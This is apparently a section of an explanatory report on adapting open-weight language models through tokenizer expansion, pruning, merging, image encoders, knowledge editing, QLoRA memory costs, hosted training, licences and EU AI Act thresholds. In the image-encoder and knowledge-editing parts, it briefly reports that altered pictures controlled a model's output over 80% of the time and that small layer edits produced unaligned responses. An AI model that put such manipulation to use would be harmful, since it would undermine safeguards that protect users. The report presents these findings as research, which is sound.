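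*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) expands the vocabulary of LFM2, a Liquid AI model, from 64,400 entries to 125,017. In a model of width 4096, 60,617 new entries would add about 248 million parameters to the embedding table, and the same number to the output matrix if it is separate. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) adds fewer parameters by having each new token share part of its embedding with a related English token. The method is 8 times as parameter-efficient as ordinary expansion.

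The main risk is that the model gets worse at the languages it already knows, because step 4 usually changes more than the new rows. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025), which adds tokens for online retail, trained every parameter in the model on text from the same sources as its earlier retail training, which should limit forgetting. A user who adds a language can mix in text from the old ones for the same reason. The new tokens can also disrupt existing skills if they appear in text the model already handled, because the model then receives one unfamiliar token in place of several familiar ones.

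### Removing layers

Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the vectors it receives and passes the result on. If a user removes a layer, the next one therefore gets an incomplete input that is still similar to those it was trained on. To find the least important layers, the user skips each one in turn and measures how much worse the model performs. The user then deletes those layers and retrains the rest, often by distillation from the original. A user who has both sets of weights can train the smaller model to match the original's probabilities for every token, not just its written answers.

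Miller and colleagues describe how NVIDIA used pruning and distillation to shrink a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion. The smaller model outperformed all models of similar size on common language benchmarks. NVIDIA also reduced Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion.

Removing layers from a model tends to harm its reasoning first. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that earlier research had removed 20% to 30% of a model's layers with little effect on simple measures such as how well it predicts text. But it found that removing far fewer layers stopped longer reasoning from improving the answers. The location of the layers matters too. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which tested removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B, removing early and middle layers caused the worst losses on school mathematics,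 some as large as 60 percentage points.

Retraining may not restore the performance a model loses when layers are removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a version of NVIDIA's smaller Llama made by removing half the layers and then retraining on about 94 billion tokens. It didn't regain the original model's performance even after further tuning on reasoning. This is only one model, and better data or more stages of training might have helped. But few users could afford even the retraining this model received. A firm that wants a small model for reasoning should first test one that its developer trained at that size.

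### Merging two tuned models

Two models tuned from the same base can become one without further training. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ_A and θ_B for the weights of the tuned models, a simple merge is

θ = θ₀ + λ_A(θ_A − θ₀) + λ_B(θ_B − θ₀)

The user chooses the factors λ_A and λ_B, which control how much of each model's change from the base to keep. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in model A and 0.9 in model B. The changes are +0.4 and −0.1, so the merged weight is 1.3 with both factors at 1 and 1.15 with both at 0.5.

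Users can merge LoRA adapters in the same way, but they have to multiply each pair of matrices before adding the results. Adding the thin matrices first gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains the unwanted products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

Miller and colleagues describe researchers who tried three methods of merging a general model with one specialised in biology. After supervised fine-tuning, the merged models performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical benchmarks. The fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much merging contributed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model.

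Merging fails when the tuned models need opposite changes to the same weights. If A raises a weight by 0.4 and B lowers it by 0.4, an equal merge cancels both changes, and the merged model may do worse than A on A's task and worse than B on B's. Trying several values of λ on validation data for both tasks takes little compute because it requires no gradients. The formula can't combine models of different shapes. Models trained separately from scratch usually merge badly even if their shapes match, because the same position in the weights has a different function in each.

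### Attaching an image encoder

A text model can learn to use pictures if another model converts them into vectors. An image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting layer converts these vectors to the width of the text model's embeddings, and the software places them before the embeddings of the user's question, much like a soft prompt. If the encoder's vectors have 1024 numbers and the text model's have 4096, a simple connecting layer has 1024 × 4096 + 4096 = 4,198,400 parameters. The user can train this layer on pictures with captions while both models stay frozen, then tune the text model on questions about pictures if the answers aren't good enough.

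Miller and colleagues describe SkinGPT-4, which connects an image model to an open language model. Researchers trained it on clinical concepts, doctors' notes and pictures of skin diseases, so that a user can submit a picture and ask about the condition. Early evaluations of its accuracy and consistency were promising. In another project, researchers gave Llama 3 the ability to process images and compressed it enough to run on a laptop and a phone, so medical pictures can stay on the device. Google also accepts pictures as training data for some Gemini models, but customers have to use Gemini's existing encoder.

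Adding an image encoder gives attackers another way to influence the model. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used specially altered pictures to control a model's output more than 80% of the time. Developers who have tested safeguards only with text therefore need to test them again with pictures. Tuning the text model on short captions can also make its other answers shorter or less accurate.

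### Editing a stored fact

Fine-tuning on a single corrected fact may change many unrelated weights. Knowledge editing tries to change only the place where the model retrieves that fact. One common approach concentrates on a matrix W in a feed-forward layer. When the model reads the name of a company, for example, this matrix receives a vector k that represents the company and returns a vector that helps later layers produce facts about it. To update the name of the company's chief executive, the user finds a layer that strongly affects the answer, records k, and uses gradient steps to find an output v that makes the model give the new name. The simplest change to the matrix that produces this output is

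W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), k is (2, 1), and the desired output is (3, 1). The formula gives W′ the rows (1.4, 0.2) and (0, 1), so W′ turns (2, 1) into (3, 1). But it also turns (1, 1) into (1.6, 1) instead of (1, 1). The edit affects every input that has something in common with k, so it could change facts about similar companies. More advanced methods reduce this interference by accounting for the inputs that the layer usually receives, but many edits to the same matrix can still add up to serious damage.

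An edit may also fail to update related facts. The model might name the new chief executive correctly but fail to say which company that person runs, much as the tuned GPT-3 couldn't reverse "A is B". Retrieval is usually safer for a fact that changes often, because the user only has to correct a document.

Changes to a single layer can also affect a model's behaviour more broadly. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which minor edits to one layer led to unaligned responses on subjects such as biotechnology and finance. In another study, researchers in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were important for safety and edited them. The models then resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on harmless prompts.

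## What still limits a user who has the weights?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can change any part of the model, but only with enough memory to hold it during training. Training usually runs on graphics processors, and those in data centres commonly have 80 GB of memory each.

### Memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In a standard setup for full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

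- 2 bytes for the weight, in the 16-bit format that the processors multiply;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because rounding could otherwise erase a small training step;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 TB, the memory of 14 processors. Training also has to keep activations from the forward pass for backpropagation. Storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest saves space. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8192, the stored inputs take 1.3 MB per token at two bytes per number, or about 10.5 GB for a batch of 8,000 tokens.

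LoRA needs much less memory because frozen weights have no gradients or running averages. A 16-bit copy of the frozen 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB. A rank-16 adapter on all its layers has about 207 million parameters, which need only 3.3 GB even at 16 bytes each.

Quantized LoRA (QLoRA) shrinks the frozen copy to 35 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If a block contains 0.12, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.31, a simple method divides each weight by the largest absolute value, 0.40, multiplies by 7 and rounds, which gives 2, −7, 1 and 5. Reversing the calculation gives 0.114, −0.400, 0.057 and 0.286, close to the original weights. QLoRA's own format uses larger blocks and places more of its 16 values near zero, where most weights lie.

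During training, the software converts each layer's weights back to 16 bits when it needs them, multiplies the layer's input by them, adds the adapter's correction and discards the converted copy. Gradients pass through the converted weights to the adapter, which stays in a more precise format. With about 1 GB for the scales, plus the adapter and the activations above, the 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 50 GB, which fits on a single processor.

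The repeated conversion slows training. The adapter also learns to correct a slightly rounded model, so a user who merges it into the original 16-bit weights should test the result again.

Most users still lack the hardware to use the largest open-weight models. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters but activates only 41 billion at a time, according to IBM. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

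| Method | Bytes per base parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 128 GB | 1.12 TB | 15.6 TB |
| LoRA with a 16-bit base | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB | 1.95 TB |
| QLoRA with a 4-bit base | 0.5 | 4 GB | 35 GB | 488 GB |

These figures leave out activations, adapters and scales. Full fine-tuning of Inkling would take at least 195 processors. With QLoRA, the frozen copy fits on a server with eight, leaving about 150 GB for everything else. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also describes Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and would need 138 GB at 4 bits. (Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing model weights.)

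QLoRA helps less when the developer has already compressed the model. An example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The weights alone would fill 20 processors.

### Renting the hardware

Hosted training lets a user adapt a large model without owning the machines needed to train it. Tinker, for example, allocates processors, schedules jobs and handles checkpoints, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains that the customer writes an ordinary Python program, which can run on a laptop.

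Suppose the firm with 400 support messages has divided them into 50 batches of eight. This shortened program trains for one epoch and then tests the result:

```python
service = tinker.ServiceClient()
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B")

for batch in batches:
    loss = trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    step = trainer.optim_step(types.AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-3))
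    loss.result()
    step.result()

trainer.save_state(name="routing-epoch-1").result()
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client(name="routing")
answer = sampler.sample(prompt=test_message, num_samples=1,
                        sampling_params=types.SamplingParams(max_tokens=5)).result()
```

It uses four main operations:

1. `forward_backward` computes the gradients for a batch. They accumulate, so two calls before an update have the effect of one larger batch.
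2. `optim_step` changes the adapter. The firm can set a new learning rate at every step.
3. `save_state` stores the adapter and Adam's running averages, so that training can resume from the same point.
4. `sample` generates text from the tuned model, here an answer to a test message.

The first two calls return immediately, and `result()` waits for the servers to finish. Sending both requests before waiting keeps the servers busy.

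The firm can change this loop in ways that OpenAI's settings don't allow. It can stop training when the validation loss rises, or reorder the remaining examples halfway through. For reinforcement learning, it can sample several answers, score them in its own program and use the scores in the next update. Its grader can search the internet or run a large simulation, which a Python grader on Foundry can't do.

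Thinking Machines offers LoRA but not full fine-tuning, and only for the base models it lists. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* names Adam as the optimizer. The four operations also can't remove layers, extend the tokenizer or attach a classification head. A customer who needs any of these changes has to use another service or other machines.

The customer can download the trained weights, but an adapter can't run without its base model. Qwen3-8B fits on a single processor, but a customer who leaves the training host with an adapter for Inkling needs several hundred gigabytes of memory or another host willing to run the adapter.

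Competing services make switching easier. Baseten uses the same names for the main operations, so the program above should need few changes to run there. Baseten also lets customers download checkpoints. It charges for dedicated processors until the customer deactivates the run, even if the customer's program has closed. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar interface that can train either a LoRA adapter or the full weights.

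Amazon's and Google's services for tuning open-weight models are closer to OpenAI's. In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock kept a tuned Llama model inside AWS, where the customer could access it. The customer had little more control over that model than over a closed one, although Meta had released the original weights. Google's service for open models, then in preview, saved the tuned weights to the customer's own cloud storage and offered full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. Both companies change their terms often, so a customer who wants the weights has reason to confirm the right to export them before training.

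### The capability gap

Even a user with unlimited hardware can't download the strongest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, for 3 December. Raschka used a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The strongest open-weight model from a US company, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

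The gap grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed leading closed models by an average of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. That stricter test is closer to Raschka's, so the gap may have shrunk since the spring, but the two estimates rely on different indexes.

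Scores on public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that some outside companies that host open-weight models may run them badly, which would make the models look worse than they are. If the factor of two applied to Raschka's figure, the gap would be about six months.

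Other measurements are in that range. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. All these estimates exclude unreleased closed models.

For fine-tuning, the more useful comparison is between models that customers can actually tune. The following scores are from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in May 2026, on which the average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points:

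| Model | Who can tune it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's active existing customers, until January 2027 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft customers with approval, by RFT | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's customers, in preview | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | No customers | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 14 points higher than the strongest model still open to tuning at OpenAI, and about the same as the one that Microsoft restricts. Only Google offered a tunable closed model that scored clearly higher, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Moonshot has since released two stronger models. A user who gives up a closed model's API to tune open weights loses the ability to prompt frontier models, but may get a stronger model to tune.

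A strong general score may not matter for a routine task. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a September review of open-weight models by the analyst firm RedMonk. RedMonk considers reaching a practical threshold more important than rank. It thinks open-weight models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026, judged against the usefulness of the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models that appeared in November 2025.

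### Missing data and uncertain successors

Without the original training data, a user who wants to limit forgetting has to mix in similar public text or have the base model generate some. The user may also know little about what the original data contained. For Inkling, the developer's description of the training data, quoted by Willison, lists public internet content, public data repositories and third-party datasets. That isn't enough detail to choose a representative sample, or to tell whether the model has seen so little of a specialist subject that it needs continued pretraining.

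The developer of an open-weight model may also withhold the weights of its successor. @IT notes that Meta moved from Llama to the closed model Muse Spark. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) warns that later models from Thinking Machines may stay closed too. A firm can keep running its tuned model indefinitely, but it may have to switch to another developer's model to benefit from later advances.

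### Licences

A licence sets out what a user may do with the weights. Inkling's is Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to run, modify and sell the model, whatever the size of their business. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they have changed.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* also permits fine-tuning and sale, but adds conditions for large businesses:

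| Activity | Inkling, Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the model for internal use | Allowed | Allowed, with no conditions based on revenue |
| Build a product on the tuned model | Allowed | Allowed; must display "Kimi K3" if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Sell access to the model or to fine-tuning | Allowed | Needs a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months |

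The support firm could use a tuned Kimi K3 to route messages, because that is internal use as long as no outsider receives the output. Sending customers replies written by the model would not be internal use, but the firm still wouldn't need an agreement, because its customers would be using a support feature without real control over the model's inputs or training. It would have to display the name only if the service passed one of the size limits.

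The effect on a hosting company is much greater. The $20 million limit counts all of the company's revenue, not just revenue from Kimi K3, and a company over the limit needs an agreement before using the model for any commercial purpose. This affects small customers indirectly, because they depend on hosts to run a model that needs 20 processors for its weights alone. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 soon after its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

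Licences can also differ within one family of models. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* contrasts that model with the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max version, whose licence has a $50 million threshold. A company that outgrows the smaller model may have to negotiate with Alibaba or use its API. Terms can also tighten from one version to the next. Kimi K2's licence had the rule about displaying the name but did not restrict hosting companies.

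An acceptable-use policy may add further rules, though it is unclear how far they apply. Thinking Machines links to such a policy from Inkling's page on Hugging Face. An independent copy of the model, published there as *Inkling*, has no restrictions beyond those in Apache 2.0. Someone who downloads that copy could reasonably argue that only the Apache terms apply.

@IT reports that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all, which matters because traditional open-source licences rely on copyright. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for machine-learning models.

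Governments can also restrict a model regardless of its licence. RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and strongest open-weight models came from China. In late July, the White House suggested that it might ban US companies from using Chinese models. Startups objected, and 235 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. To avoid this risk, a US firm may reasonably choose Inkling over Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model.

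### The EU rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of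 10²³ FLOP for others.

Someone whose modification crosses the threshold normally has duties only for that modification, such as documenting the new training data. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this much must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

An ordinary LoRA run is nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate for training compute is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, so the original training took about

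6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The threshold is a third of Inkling's estimated training compute, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a company trains a LoRA adapter for three epochs on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Full fine-tuning on those 30 million tokens would take 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and LoRA needs about two thirds as much, or 4.9 × 10¹⁸. The company would have to do roughly 750,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The estimate also puts Inkling just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so a company that did reach the threshold could face the full set of duties.

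Even heavy continued pretraining usually stays below the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens, about 1% of the 2 trillion Meta had used. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. The threshold is a poor measure of risk, however, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Users who stay below it still have any duties the AI Act attaches to particular uses, such as sorting job applicants.

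The Commission's FAQ applies the rule to anyone who modifies or fine-tunes a model, with no separate threshold for API customers. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains, however, that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. A customer's API job doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the provider runs the training on the customer's behalf. The customer seems the more likely modifier, since the customer chooses the data and the purpose.

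The answer hardly matters in practice, because even a very large fine-tuning job through OpenAI's API would probably fall below the compute thresholds. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-4.1, so a customer might have to use the fallback thresholds, the lower of which is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A 512 MB training file holds roughly 128 million tokens, and training on it for 50 epochs, the most OpenAI accepts, would bring the total to 6.4 billion. If GPT-4.1 had 100 billion active parameters, an illustrative figure, the job would take about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about a ninth of the lower threshold, and almost no customer would want a job nearly that large.

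## Which route has given better results, and for what?

Access to a model's weights allows more kinds of change, but it doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task. Miller and colleagues studied what researchers do with open and closed models. Other studies, most of them small, compare how well the fine-tuned models perform.

### What researchers do with each kind of model

Miller and colleagues chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mainly by their downloads and their appearances on a public leaderboard. They searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of these models in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Of the resulting 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that needed its weights, though 16 of the 258 are duplicates because some papers used several families. They counted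 a use only if they could support it with a quotation from the paper.

They also reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, always by prompting. The eight papers on API tuning mentioned earlier came from a separate search, and all tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Does it need weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly |
| Examining internals | 27% | Mostly |
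| Compression | 27% | Always |
| Other modifications | 16% | Always |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Always |
| Combining models | 8% | Always |
| Hardware tests | 1% | Always |
| Prompting | Left out of this sample | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can involve several uses. The last column shows Miller and colleagues' main finding, that five uses always need weights, two mostly do and one doesn't. The two that mostly do are fine-tuning and examination, because some APIs allow a limited version of each. Testing how fast a model runs on a phone is an example of a use that always needs weights, since they have to be put on the phone.

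The shares are less reliable than this classification. Miller and colleagues removed prompting-only papers from the open sample but kept them in the closed one, which partly explains the contrast between varied uses of open models and plain prompting of closed ones. The lack of tuning in the closed sample is also unsurprising, since Claude 3 Haiku became tunable only in July 2024, too late for most of the papers. The open sample is old, covering 2019 to 2024, and GPT-2 accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. Ranking by citations probably favours papers that introduce a technique over routine applications, which an API could often handle.

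Another weakness of the classification is that it depends on what one company offered. Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's API as their standard and counted DPO as a use that needs weights. OpenAI had added DPO by June 2025, but the researchers in the sample couldn't have used it through the API when they wrote their papers.

Later services make the two routes even harder to tell apart. Tinker allows some custom fine-tuning of released models without a private copy of the weights. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), researchers used it to train Qwen3.5-9B, choosing the rank and learning-rate schedule themselves.

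Amazon's Nova models are a stronger challenge because they are closed. Since July 2025, Amazon has offered continued pretraining of Nova through SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, without releasing the weights. Its Nova Forge service, launched that December, also lets customers start from earlier checkpoints and mix Amazon's training data with their own. Most people who download an open-weight model can't do either, because the developer published only the final weights. Continued pretraining therefore belongs with the uses that mostly need weights, which changes the count to four, three and one. None of the closed-model services described so far lets a customer prune a model, merge it with another or run it on different hardware.

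### Teaching new facts

Miller and colleagues chose OpenAI's API as their yardstick partly because it was better than its competitors at adding knowledge to a model. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, had tested this on three OpenAI models and two Google ones. Their dataset has 625 training questions about recent news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. They trained on the questions and answers for up to 30 epochs, then asked 1,075 altered questions to see whether the models could use what they had learned. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is the better of the two Gemini 1.5 models:

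| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| News, reworded question | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 |
| News, year changed to a future one | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Invented people, reworded question | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 |
| Medical guideline, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 | 22 |
| Renamed function, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

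The OpenAI models memorised the news answers perfectly but often couldn't apply what they had learned. After training on a report that it was 103 degrees at a baseball game in September 2024, a model gave the same temperature for a game on the same day in 2030. The tuned models were right at most 39% of the time, worse than guessing, when asked whether one invented person was heavier than another.

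Wu and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, and the five models they tested are now old. They did not test any open-weight models, so the poor results could come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the APIs.

Someone with the weights can try different kinds of training. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes teaching a Qwen model the contents of industrial technical reports. LoRA barely changed the results, but full fine-tuning raised the share of questions with an entirely correct set of answers from 28.5% to 42%. The paper's conclusion that LoRA cannot affect a model's knowledge is too strong, since an adapter can memorise text up to its capacity, and a different rank or learning rate might have helped. Even with full fine-tuning, the model failed to give a fully correct answer to more than half the questions, which is a reason to try retrieval first.

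### The same task by both routes

Three studies each tuned open and closed models on one task. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, taught models to answer in a conversational style. Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, had models judge whether students' short answers showed an understanding of particular concepts. Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models*, tuned models to turn software requirements into test plans.

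| Study and measure | Training examples | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquardt and Brule: share of answers in the target style | 100 to 9,000 | Llama 3.2 1B: over 90% in most set-ups, even with 100 examples | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini: much the same |
| Walsh and colleagues: F1 | 148 | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.165 → 0.408, or 0.653 with synthetic examples | GPT-4o mini: 0.681 → 0.735 |
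| Moradi and colleagues: quality out of 100 | 2,583 | Ministral 8B: 65.9 → 71.3; Llama 3.1 8B: 63.8 → 67.9 | GPT-4.1: 74.2 → 78.3; GPT-4.1 mini: 74.1 → 79.7; GPT-4.1 nano: 72.8 → 64.7 |

The closed models scored higher in the second and third studies, but they also started higher. Tuning improved Ministral by 5.5 points and GPT-4.1 mini by 5.6. Much of the difference therefore comes from the base models. The open models tuned in the three studies had at most 8 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the strongest open-weight models available today.

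The small open model was good enough for style. Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as conversational if it reached a certain score on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which is based on the length of words and sentences. Models can learn to use short words and sentences from very few examples. But the larger closed models' answers were closer in meaning to the reference answers, so a firm that cares about content as well as tone may still prefer them.

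F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds. In the grading study, tuning raised GPT-4o mini's recall from 0.55 to 0.74 but lowered its precision from 0.94 to 0.75, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. A teacher who wants to avoid giving undeserved credit might prefer the untuned model.

Walsh and colleagues improved Llama by adding 1,000 training examples that Gemini 1.5 Flash had written for 45 cents. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the same data, so Llama's score of 0.653 and GPT-4o mini's 0.735 come from different amounts of training. All the test answers came from only three lessons.

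Tuned Ministral scored 1.4 points below GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest of the untuned GPT-4.1 models, though Moradi and colleagues describe it as comparable to them. They tried 12 LoRA configurations for each open model and reported the best, which gives the open models a small advantage. But their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was a thousand times lower than the one O'Neill and colleagues found best, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap. They tuned the closed models on Azure with default settings, which may also explain why GPT-4.1 nano got worse. GPT-4o judged the answers of both the open and closed models and may favour the style of other OpenAI models.

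Each study compared its tuned models only with untuned versions of the same models. GPT-5.4 was already available when Moradi and colleagues published in April 2026, but a firm can't tell from their results whether to tune GPT-4.1 mini or simply prompt the newer model.

### Tuned models against newer untuned ones

Other studies do include stronger untuned models, but they rarely tune a closed model as well. *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) compares tuned Qwen3 and Llama models with an untuned GPT-4.1. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 untuned: the weights were closed, and there was too little data for models of that size. Neither reason is convincing for GPT-4.1, because Microsoft still offered to tune it in June 2026 and Marquardt and Brule had obtained clear effects from 100 examples.

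Small tuned models do best where the right answer depends on a local convention. In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025), researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API to grade answers to three questions. The tuned model was right 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for the newer GPT-4o without tuning. A general model lacks the details of how a particular teacher marks unless someone explains them or supplies examples.

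The advantage can be even larger when the score depends on wording. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) tests how well models predict what a person will do next on a screen, and scores each prediction by how close it is in meaning to a reference text. On 661 examples, a tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.783, against 0.482 for GPT-5.5 and 0.459 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two closed models received instructions but no examples. The tuned model probably scored higher partly because it had learned how the reference texts are written, and a few examples in the closed models' prompts might have narrowed the gap.

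*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. The task is to identify which functions in a program call one another. After training on 8,454 programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached an F1 of 71.2, compared with 60.0 for GPT-5.4 and 72.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 65.1. The researchers examined the remaining errors and concluded that tuning had mostly corrected mismatches in how the models recorded their answers, rather than improving their understanding of code.

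Tuning helps less when a task needs broad ability. In *Programming with Data* (2026), a tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.0 across 16 test sets. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 60.7, but GPT-5.4 scored 76.8 without tuning. A specialised dataset can sometimes overcome such a gap. Miller and colleagues describe researchers at Ohio State University who tuned open models on chemistry. One beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks, though both closed models have long since had stronger successors.

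A more recent comparison also puts more work into the untuned side. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) pits a LoRA-tuned Qwen3.8-27B against Jev, an untuned decision model that the researchers called through an API. An optimizer had improved the wording of the questions for Jev and for an untuned copy of Qwen:

| Task | Tuned Qwen | Untuned Qwen | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 68.9 | 45.3 | 62.4 |
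| Writer's stance on a subject | 79.5 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 63.5 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

Tuning scored higher in all three comparisons with Jev, but by only 1.8 to 6.5 points. The tuned scores come from a single training run per task. A firm with only a few labelled examples could reasonably start with a well-written prompt and use those examples to measure how much accuracy is left to gain.

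### What the two routes cost

Few of these studies report complete costs. *Fine-tuning in a world of APIs* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, puts OpenAI's training charges at roughly $0.008 to $0.012 per 1,000 tokens. At those prices, training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each for three epochs would cost about $240 to $360.

According to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), renting an H100, a processor widely used for training, cost about $2 an hour in December 2025. At 30% of its theoretical speed, an H100 should take about an hour to train an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the same 30 million tokens, which would cost about $2. This comparison somewhat overstates the open route's price advantage, because the closed model may be larger and OpenAI's price includes setting up and running the job.

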